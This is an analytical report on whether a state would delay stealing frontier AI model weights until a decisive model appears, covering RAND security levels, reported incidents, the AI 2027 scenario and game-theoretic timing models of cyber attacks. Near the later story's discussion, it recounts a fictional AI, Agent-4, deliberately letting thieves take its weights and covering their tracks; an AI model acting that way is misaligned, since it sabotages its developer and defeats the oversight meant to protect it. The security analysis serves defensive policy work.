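# Whether a State Could Wait and Steal Only the Decisive AI Model

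## The argument that a state can afford to wait

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights using enormous amounts of text and other data, and the weights come to hold nearly everything the model has learned. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell only access to the models. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights and has enough computers can run the model without the company. Security specialists therefore worry that foreign states will steal weights, especially those of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best models that existed when it was developed.

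Defenders of AI laboratories often concede that they could not stop a strong state that made stealing a model a top priority, but argue that they could slow it down and that each month of delay keeps a rival a month further behind. Critics reply that a state need not steal the first model it can reach. It can hold its means of attack in reserve until a developer produces a decisive model, one that would change the outcome of a contest between states rather than only improve its holder's position. A delay that ends before that model exists would then set the state back very little.

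### What a thief gains and still lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, argues for guarding weights above other assets because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and refinements of method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits would not apply on the thief's own machines.

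In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee doubts that a state could profit by selling access to a stolen model, since it would have to undercut a company with far more computers. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but freely available models only a few months behind the frontier would hold the price down. Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer uses internally and has not yet released, provided that it speeds up AI research, and this is the kind of theft the critics have in mind. If such a model made research five times faster, a lagging state could use it in its own program and might overtake the leader.

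A state that steals a model early and cannot build on it will soon have an outdated model, which is one reason to wait for a better one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build models. Stolen weights give a state a working capability immediately, without further research. Algorithmic insights help it build successive generations of models (a generation is one major step in a developer's line of models), but only if it also has computing power, data and skilled engineers. Weights reveal some of the methods used to build them, so even an early theft teaches the state something. But models become outdated quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

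A government that wants thousands of copies of a model working around the clock on research or intelligence would also face a considerable bill, even though the price per thousand tokens is trivial for a single user. A state short of data centers could steal a decisive model and still be unable to run enough copies to get a decisive effect.

### Classes of attacker and levels of defense

Most discussion of weight security uses two scales from RAND's 2024 report. One ranks attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The other ranks defenses by security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level is meant to counter the attack class with the same number. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

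| Attack class | Comparable effort | Typical attackers | Matching defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources and real access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
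| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they prioritize most. That scarcity gives a state a reason to wait besides the fear of discovery, since stealing a model that will be obsolete in a year is a poor use of a thousand specialists.

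RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, whereas a system at a lower level "can likely thwart" operations in the corresponding category. In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community. The specialists it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

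Two years later the laboratories were still some way from that goal. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, frontier companies were broadly at SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. The companies publish too little for outsiders to check this estimate closely. Anthropic described two partial steps beyond SL3. One was a control that lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. The other was a cap on outgoing data, which it enforced at the network level, although SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

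SL5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary draft published on behalf of a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the laboratories. The task force wants SL5 to be within reach by 2028 or 2029, and wants a laboratory to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Special buildings, secure chips and vetted staff take years to prepare, so work on them has to start well before a laboratory needs SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo likewise proposes a national program to keep SL5 available in case it becomes strategically important.

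The defenders also intend to wait. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case, which is roughly the situation in which Banerjee thinks theft would be most worthwhile. A laboratory that postpones its strongest security until then must anticipate the decisive model at least six months ahead, which gives an attacker already inside those six months to act.

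In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first, ahead of every technical measure on the list.

### The public record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. No later case seems to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. This conclusion is tentative, because a company or government that discovers such a theft may prefer to keep it secret.

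Several incidents came close in one respect or another:

- RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.
- An intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) adds that the breach is not believed to have exposed training data or algorithms.
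- In April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. The group could reportedly use the model, which is a different matter from carrying off the weights.
- Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which copies part of its ability and leaves the weights where they are. Just Security, a law and policy journal, discusses campaigns of this kind that came to light in February 2026.

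The absence of confirmed thefts is consistent with states waiting, but also with states having tried and failed, having no interest in the models of 2025, or having succeeded without anyone noticing. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore not enough to determine whether any state is waiting, and the critics' argument has to be judged on its premises.

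### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The state can gain access to the developer's systems or staff, or can keep access it already has.
2. That access survives the wait.
3. One generation of model matters far more to the contest between states than the others do.
4. The state can recognize that generation in time to steal it and use it.
5. A theft will probably expose the access that made it possible.

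Conclusion: the state does best to leave the earlier models alone, and delay before the decisive model buys the defender little.

A state that steals a middling model early risks exposure. It will probably lose its access, and the developer will tighten its defenses just before the model that matters arrives. The state can avoid this by waiting, so long as its access lasts and it can tell when to steal. Suppose that a laboratory's defenses would hold off a determined state for two years, and that the decisive model is three years away. During those two years, the defenses protect only models that the state did not intend to take. In the third year it copies the decisive one, as it would have done if the defenses had held for only six months. The defenses would lengthen the developer's lead time, the period in which its side has a capability and a rival cannot yet use an equal one, only if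 they held past the arrival of the decisive model.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast, depicts the choice between stealing now and waiting. A mathematical model of hidden resources gives the conditions under which waiting is advantageous. Opponents dispute different parts of the argument.

Security engineers working toward SL5 deny that the state will have access when the decisive model exists. Removing a company's best model is much harder than reaching its network, because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in enclosures that physically limit how much data can leave, so that the file could not get out even if other protections failed. The engineers' claim is plausible as a forecast, but it does not describe 2026, because nobody has yet built the whole system.

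People who find intruders for a living are more likely to doubt that access lasts. Companies replace machines, repair software and reorganize teams, and a fast-growing AI company does so all the time. RAND, however, states that most advanced intrusions persist for years before discovery. Its evidence is indirect, since the study it cites is about the lifetimes of unknown software flaws, and a flaw can stay secret long after an intruder has lost access to a particular network.

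A third group expects the benefits of AI to arrive gradually and rejects the idea that one generation matters far more than the rest. If every generation adds to a state's economy, weapons and research, then a state that waits gives up gains each year, and a defender who delays theft denies it those gains. On this view, the usual case for delaying theft still holds almost entirely.

A state that waits may also fail to recognize the decisive model in time. A company may use its most capable models internally for some time before the public hears of them, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes internal models as the most opaque to the outside world. The state could steal a model one generation too early, or learn of the decisive one only after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

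The premise about exposure differs from the others because rejecting it does not help the defender. Banerjee mentions that attackers may get only "one chance", since laboratories would tighten security after a theft, but adds that many chances would not be surprising because security is hard. If a state can steal repeatedly without losing access, it no longer has its main reason to wait, and it can take the early models as well as the decisive one.

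### Three kinds of reserve

"Access" covers several things that a state might hold back, and they do not keep equally well.

A foothold is a hidden presence in the developer's network, close to the target but on machines that the developer owns, inspects and eventually discards. Even an undetected foothold can become useless. If a laboratory moves its weights to an isolated network of the sort Thiergart and colleagues propose, an intruder in the old office systems has nothing worth taking.

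An exploit is a way to take advantage of a software flaw. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which rely on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit that the state has not used leaves no trace for the laboratory to find, but it loses its value once someone else discovers the flaw and the maker repairs it. A flaw in widely used software can be exploited against many targets. RAND points out that each use risks revealing the flaw, so an intelligence service has to weigh an AI laboratory against the other targets it could reach with the same exploit. RAND also expects capable states to hold several unreported flaws at a time. Losing one would hurt such a state but leave it with others to use.

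Recruits are employees or contractors who have agreed to help the state, or whom it can pressure into helping. A software update can't remove them, but they change teams, resign, lose their nerve or lose access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models, which would prevent a lone recruit from authorizing one. Even a recruit who never gets access to the weights can report what the company is building, which can help the state recognize the model worth stealing.

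A state that holds several means of access in reserve can wait more safely if any one of them would be enough for the theft than if it needs them all. Suppose that a foothold, an exploit and a recruit each have an 80 percent chance of still being usable after a year, independently of one another. If any one is enough, the chance that the state can still carry out the theft is more than 99 percent. If it needs all three, the chance falls to about 51 percent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically combine several methods, in sequence or in parallel. Each additional barrier around the weights makes it more likely that a patient attacker will need all of its methods to work.

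## The AI 2027 scenario: steal now or hold out for a better model

The fullest published account of a state facing this choice is fictional. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe an invented American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI better than people at every task by the end of 2027. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and present the scenario as one of many possible futures. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

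"AI 2027" is useful here because a story has to give specific dates, speeds and motives, and readers can dispute each of them. It is not evidence that a real state would behave as the fictional one does.

### The choice in mid-2026

OpenBrain's model Agent-1 is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 it lets the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI, and China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has roughly 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, much of it from older chips.

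In mid-2026 China's leader commits to a national AI program, and the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They already steal research secrets routinely, but the weights are harder to take because they are a multi-terabyte file on a well-guarded server. The agencies think they can steal the file with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leadership wonders whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a more advanced model, by which time OpenBrain's security may be too strong to breach.

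The chapter ends without an answer, but figures elsewhere in *AI 2027* allow a rough one.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to research without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further improvement | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times |

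Suppose that China could use a stolen model as well as OpenBrain does, and had no useful models of its own. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 would give it an extra half-month of progress every month, or about four months' worth by February 2027. Stealing Agent-2 that February instead would give it two extra months every month, and in less than three months it would be further ahead than if it had stolen Agent-1. By the end of 2027, the late theft would have added about 20 months of progress and the early one about nine. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless it cuts the chance of success by more than about half. The mathematical model of hidden resources covers this trade-off in general form. This calculation understates the benefit of stealing early in one respect, because it ignores any better models that China could have built with Agent-1's help.

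### The theft of Agent-2

Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. OpenBrain keeps it for internal use. The only people who know everything it can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the US government. Someone mentions nationalizing the company, but the president holds off and adds security requirements to its defense contract. These come too late. China's leaders recognize Agent-2's importance and order its theft, which succeeds even though a monitoring system detects the unusual transfer and alerts the company.

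Russia also tries to steal the same model and fails. AI 2027 says the Russians "waited too long" and had not spent the resources to infiltrate the right places. China also waited, passing up Agent-1, but it had been recruiting spies and gaining access all along. A state that postpones its preparations as well as the theft may be unable to steal the decisive model when it appears. Waiting as China did is expensive, because the state has to maintain its spies and access for years before it gets the weights.

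When the theft is discovered, China loses its access and also faces retaliation. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The cyberattacks do little damage, but only because China has by then moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to an isolated and heavily protected site. A state without such a site would have to account for retaliation if its theft were detected, whether it stole early or late.

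Stealing Agent-2 narrows China's lag from six months to two. By August, however, Chinese AI is multiplying the speed of research by 10 and American AI by 25, a difference that AI 2027 attributes mainly to China's shortage of computers. Agent-2 was therefore not a decisive model, since China is still behind after stealing it. Agent-4, a much stronger candidate, appears seven months after the theft, when OpenBrain is far better protected. Chinese officials discuss another attempt in August, but the country expects to have to train its own models from then on. By the critics' advice, China stole too early, and it did so because it could not count on being able to steal a later model.

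### What the story takes for granted

A single, well-timed theft looks natural in *AI 2027* partly because OpenBrain has few models worth stealing. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are the only major ones between the start of 2027 and December, when the company's security becomes very strong. Each is clearly better than the last, so a thief has few options to compare. But even in the scenario, the models are less distinct than their names suggest, because OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2 and updates its weights every day. A thief therefore gets whichever version exists on the day of the theft.

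China also has excellent information. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, estimates the share of employees with broad access to recent secrets who are passing them to China. The share starts at 0.5 percent and peaks in 2026 at 1 percent of the roughly 2,000 people with such access, or about 20 informants. OpenBrain then cuts access to about 200 people and later to about 100, and China loses its last spy in August 2027. The starting figure is an informed guess based loosely on the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project, and the real rate at AI companies could be much lower.

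China has so many informants that it hardly has to guess which model is worth stealing. Before it loses its last spy, it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, though it can no longer steal either model. Dean expects secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. An important idea may fit into a kilobyte of text, and an employee can reproduce it from memory. A state might therefore know exactly when the decisive model has arrived and still be unable to steal it.

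The remaining assumptions are that China gets only one chance to steal a model and that it stays two or three months behind afterward. Both depend on how quickly OpenBrain can make a second theft difficult.

### Security measured in months

Dean adds a time limit to RAND's security levels. In the supplement, a company reaches a given level for its weights if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing the matching class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. A company can therefore meet the standard even if the attacker would succeed given more time.

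After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the high-capacity internet connections out of its data centers. According to a note in *AI 2027*, Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so a theft like the previous one would now take more than three months. China could still mount a larger, more invasive operation, but US intelligence agencies are confident they would see the preparations.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China is only two months behind. If it keeps pace, it will match today's American model on its own in two months, so a theft that takes three would deliver a model it had already surpassed. A limit on how fast the weights can leave therefore protects the decisive model itself, from the day the developer finishes it. This gives defenders a better answer to the critics than the usual appeal to delay.

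The protection is weaker against a state that is further behind. A country two years behind would still gain 21 months from a theft that took three. The protection is also weak if a three-month-old copy of the decisive model is still good enough to change the outcome. The three-month estimate depends on how much data the thief has to move, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) calculates that compressing a model could shorten its theft from months to days.

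Dean expects the leading American company to need about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5, even with heavy government support. The security professionals he polled at workshops mostly agreed that SL5 would need the government's help and more than six months of work, which is longer than the SL5 task force hopes. In the scenario, the full defenses are not in place until around December 2027, after Agent-4.

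### One theft or several

Soon after publication, a reader objected that it was naive to expect China to steal OpenBrain's weights only once or twice, since China had insiders at the company and knew how it built its models. A co-author replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The scenario includes only one theft for two main reasons. First, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. Second, China was only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so it had too little to gain from another theft to justify the extra effort.

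The argument about effort is persuasive for a theft that takes months to prepare. The argument that China is only slightly behind fits less well with the rest of the story. By August 2027 both governments believe that small differences in AI capability will soon become critical military gaps, and OpenBrain's research is accelerating faster than China's. If a two-month lag matters that much, China has more reason to try again in August than it had to steal Agent-2 in February, and it should be willing to commit more to the attempt.

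A researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release leaned the other way on this close question. His best guess was that China would steal again, getting at least what Agent-3 or Agent-4 had learned in the later stages of training and probably the full weights too. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data because developers were moving toward smaller models with more of this later training, and because stronger compression seemed possible. He thought a single theft was less likely but still plausible, because progress in the scenario is so fast that there is time for only a few month-long operations before very powerful AI exists.

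China does steal twice in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027. Two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, while China is more than six months behind and has spies in all three companies. China takes Agent-2 in early 2027, in another unsubtle operation, and the White House strengthens security at each company. In October China takes Agent-4 without OpenBrain finding out. By early November the United States has fallen behind for the first time.

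Here the early theft does not prevent China from stealing the more valuable model later. But the second theft succeeds because Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work and has goals that conflict with the company's, deliberately lets the thieves through and covers their tracks. The hackers do not know about this. An intelligence service could not plan on such help, so the story is weak support for stealing early and often. It does illustrate how much the case for waiting depends on detection.

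### How the forecast has held up

When the authors published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They have revised their forecasts several times since:

- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.
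- In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

In the August review, Lifland and colleagues also judged the mid-2026 chapter, in which China faces its dilemma, "more of a miss" than the chapter before it. The six-month gap between the countries was about right, since one measure put the real gap at about seven months. But they had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects or given overwhelming priority to acquiring computing power. In the story, that commitment drives the intelligence agencies to plan the theft. A government that cares less about AI might not use one of its few top-priority operations to steal any model.

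They also doubted that the leading companies had reached SL3, the rating that the scenario gives OpenBrain in mid-2026 and that *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the real companies. Their reason was that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, though they acknowledged that the model weights might be better protected than the companies as a whole.

The most recent revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), returned the forecast to the original year. It predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The prediction relied most heavily on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) replied that faster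 AI research does not by itself show that AI will soon surpass experts in every field.

If such a model arrives in 2027, Lifland and colleagues expect that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. The SL5 task force is aiming to have the strongest defenses ready in 2028 or 2029, so on this forecast a state that had waited for this kind of AI researcher could try to steal it before then.

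## A mathematical model of when to use a hidden resource

In *AI 2027*, China's choice between stealing an earlier model and waiting for a later one depends on how much more the later one is worth and how likely China is to lose its access in the meantime. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers the same trade-off for other ways of surprising an enemy, including double agents, broken codes and new weapons. Using one of them may reveal it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion that may come.

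*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies this reasoning to computer networks. It models an attacker that already has a "resource", meaning a way into a target's systems. A resource can be one zero-day exploit, several exploits that work together, or an insider, so the model covers the kinds of access that a patient attacker might hold in reserve.

### Stakes, stealth and persistence

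The model divides time into periods, such as years, and has five quantities:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the attacker would gain by using the resource in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes. It also knows how likely each level of stakes is in any future period, but not when a given level will occur.
- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource still works one period later if the attacker uses it now.
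- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the resource still works one period later if the attacker leaves it unused.
- The discount rate, *w*, is the present worth of a gain of 1 that arrives one period later. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.
- The threshold, *T*, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.

The attacker chooses only the threshold. With a low threshold, the attacker uses the resource often for small gains, while a high one saves it for important occasions that may come too late. *G(T)* is the average gain when the attacker acts.

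The value of the resource, *V*, then has two parts. If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker collects the gain and has a chance *S* of still owning a working resource next period. If they do not, it collects nothing now and has the better chance *P*. Weighting each part by its probability gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Because *V* appears on both sides, the next step is to collect its terms and solve:

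V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The attacker works out this value for each possible threshold and chooses the threshold with the highest one.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die. Each year the stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with equal probability. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the discount rate is 0.9. An attacker with a threshold of 3 acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average when it acts. The top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5, or 3. The bottom is 1 − 0.72 + (4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.52. Dividing 3 by 0.52 gives a value of 5.77, the highest for any threshold.

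A shorter calculation also shows why 3 is the right threshold. Using the resource lowers its chance of survival from *P* to *S*, and a surviving resource is worth *V* next year. Using it therefore gives up w(P − S)V in expected future value, here 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. The lowest roll that exceeds this loss is 3.

Persistence and stealth both make a resource more valuable, but greater persistence favors waiting, while greater stealth favors using the resource sooner. Axelrod and Iliev first vary persistence and set stealth at half its value. If persistence is 0.4 or less, the attacker should use the resource every year, whatever the stakes, because it will probably lose the resource anyway. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for stakes of 4. They then hold persistence at 0.8 and vary stealth. Once stealth reaches 0.7, the attacker should use the resource every year, because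 doing so adds little risk of losing it.

### Rare, large stakes

The stakes in international politics are less even than the rolls of a die, since a few events matter far more than all the others. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They conclude that the attacker should then be more patient, but they do not calculate the values. The last column gives the values from their formula, with persistence, stealth and the discount rate as before.

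| Lowest roll on which the attacker acts | Chance of acting in a given year | Value with payoffs 1 to 6 | Value with payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 83% | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 67% | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| 5 | 33% | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 17% | 2.94 | 15.7 |

The best threshold rises from the third-lowest payoff to the fourth-lowest, which is now 8. So low stealth, high persistence and large stakes in rare events all favor waiting. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, waiting gains nothing, and the attacker should use the resource right away and for as long as possible.

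The last row of the table counts against the critics' argument, because an attacker that holds out for the top payoff does worse than one that acts every year, even though the top payoff is twice the next. The attacker that holds out has only an even chance of still having a working resource when the first 32 comes up. Holding out becomes the best policy only if the top payoff exceeds about 91, or nearly six times the next one. The advice to steal only the decisive model therefore holds only if that model is worth several times as much as any other the state could have stolen, or if access is much more durable than in this example.

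Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they observe when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may already have the means to attack and be waiting for an important enough event.

### How well the cases fit

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to three cyber campaigns and a trade dispute.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev reason that it had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-day exploits, and comparatively good stealth, because it avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's program would be worth much less once Iran had a nuclear weapon. All three factors favor immediate use, which they say apparently happened.

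The history of the worm makes this less certain. Symantec's report *Stuxnet 0.5* describes a version that was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. eWeek reported that this version, unlike later ones, exploited no Microsoft flaws, so the four exploits cannot explain why the attackers would have hurried to release it. They may simply have needed the two years between those dates to build and deliver it. The early version does support the claim of good stealth, because Symantec dates the discovery of Stuxnet to July 2010, even though someone submitted a sample to a public malware scanning service in 2007.

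The second case is Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, shortly after Stuxnet became public. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach critical infrastructure, which was on isolated networks. Errors in the program suggest that the attackers prepared it hastily, and Aramco noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such poor stealth would normally be a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing by high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. But they have no separate measure of those stakes. If an analyst may infer high stakes from the attack itself, any early attack will fit the model.

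Routine Chinese espionage against foreign companies is the case most similar to stealing model weights, but it fits Axelrod and Iliev's mathematical model less easily. Targets often discovered the intrusions, and the stakes at the time were not especially high, so one might expect China to have saved its resources. Axelrod and Iliev suggest two possible reasons it did not. China may have expected its resources to expire soon, or it may have expected good stealth against some targets, because a few had taken years to notice an intrusion. Either reason would make the mathematical model consistent with the facts, but Axelrod and Iliev do not establish that either was true.

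A state that steals industrial secrets every day may still treat a frontier model differently. Smeets suggests in *A Matter of Time* that states may use cyberweapons less than espionage tools because cyberweapons have a short useful life. The purpose of stealing weights is espionage, but its effect on the attacker's access may be closer to that of using a weapon, because moving a file of several terabytes is much easier to notice than copying a few documents. If so, the theft has low stealth, and frequent small thefts of documents are a poor guide to when a state would steal a model.

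The fourth case is China's 2010 halt to exports of rare earths, materials that the electronics and car industries need. China imposed it after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that September, following a collision near disputed islands. China controlled 97 percent of world exports. Its hold on the market had lasted for years and would probably have continued, so persistence was high. Stealth was very low because other countries began investing in their own production as soon as they saw the danger. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the export halt for a more serious dispute.

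That is reasonable advice, but as evidence of how states behave, the case counts against the critics. It is the only one of the four in which the model clearly favors waiting, and the state did not wait. None of the four shows a government holding a resource back for years and then using it at the decisive moment. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because outsiders rarely learn of a resource that its owner has not used.

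Early reactions to the paper were mixed. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told The Conversation that the model deserved credit for fitting past examples. Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist then at the University of Kent, objected on his blog that the case studies never assign values to the variables or use the formula, but he found the concepts very useful for discussing how a situation changes. He also told The Conversation that the model was too simple for Stuxnet, which would have failed if Iran had fixed even one of the four flaws. This last objection is easier to answer, because persistence can stand for the chance that all the necessary parts survive, and Axelrod and Iliev cite the number of exploits as a reason for low persistence.

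### Paulson and Griffin's objections

*Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin of Penn State, is the most detailed criticism. They argue that the original paper defines stakes too vaguely to be useful, since politicians in a tense situation tend to regard every decision as high-stakes. They also object that it leaves out losses. The allegation that American intelligence had tapped the German chancellor's phone damaged relations between the two countries, and an attacker should weigh such harm before it acts. Axelrod and Iliev do mention possible losses, but only as something to include in the estimate of gain.

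Their third objection matters most for AI. In the original model, each year's stakes are rolled independently, whereas real stakes usually depend on what they were before. A rule about how high the stakes must be also answers the question of when to act only indirectly, because it gives no date.

Paulson and Griffin therefore drop the threshold and calculate the value of using a resource at each possible date, with gains and losses that can change over time. They prove that when gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, the attacker should use the resource at once if the expected gains outweigh the losses, and never use it otherwise. When the gains are larger, waiting only delays them and risks losing the resource.

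The paper also simulates gains that move up or down at random. With a persistence of 0.8, a stealth of 0.2 and small movements, the best date was usually the last of the ten steps allowed. With movements ten times as large, it was usually about the first step. The paper concludes that volatile gains favor early use, but this conclusion is weak because the best date was picked after each simulated history had run to its end. A real attacker has to decide without knowing the rest of the history. In the paper's Stuxnet example, however, greater volatility made immediate use the best choice less often.

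Paulson and Griffin do give the variables values when they return to the four cases, but they choose those values to fit the story. For the Aramco attack, they find that immediate use was right if the initial gain exceeded 5.7 in one version of their model and 11.3 in another, on a scale with no natural unit. For routine Chinese espionage, immediate use is the better choice in one version but mostly not in the other. They agree with Axelrod and Iliev that China used its control over rare earths too soon. Their criticism of the original model is stronger than their replacement for it, and the objection about time is the one worth applying to AI models.

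### When each model is worth more than the last

Axelrod and Iliev did not write about AI. The extension of their model below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

A state that hopes to steal a frontier model does not face a die roll. The value of what it could steal tends to rise from one generation to the next, and it can partly predict the rise. Let one period be one generation. The cost of using the resource has the same form as before. The state should wait if

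w(P − S) × (value next period of a working resource) > gain from stealing today's model

Suppose first that a theft always exposes the state's access, so that stealth is zero and the state can steal only once. Suppose also that each generation is worth *g* times as much to the thief as the one before. If today's model is worth 1, stealing it brings 1. Waiting for the next brings *g*, but only with probability *P*, and the state discounts the gain by *w*. Waiting one more generation is therefore better if

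wPg > 1

With a discount rate of 0.9 and a persistence of 0.7, *g* must exceed 1 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.59, so each model would have to be worth at least 59 percent more than the last. In the *AI 2027* example, stealing Agent-2 gained China about 2.2 times as much as stealing Agent-1, so waiting was better as long as *wP* stayed above 0.45.

The required growth is much higher if a thief can keep its access after a theft. Suppose that only one more model is coming, persistence is 0.7 and stealth is 0.35. A state that steals today's model then has some chance of also stealing the next one, so it should hold back only if the next model is worth more than 3.17 times as much as today's, which is double the earlier threshold. If stealth equals persistence, the state has no reason to hold back.

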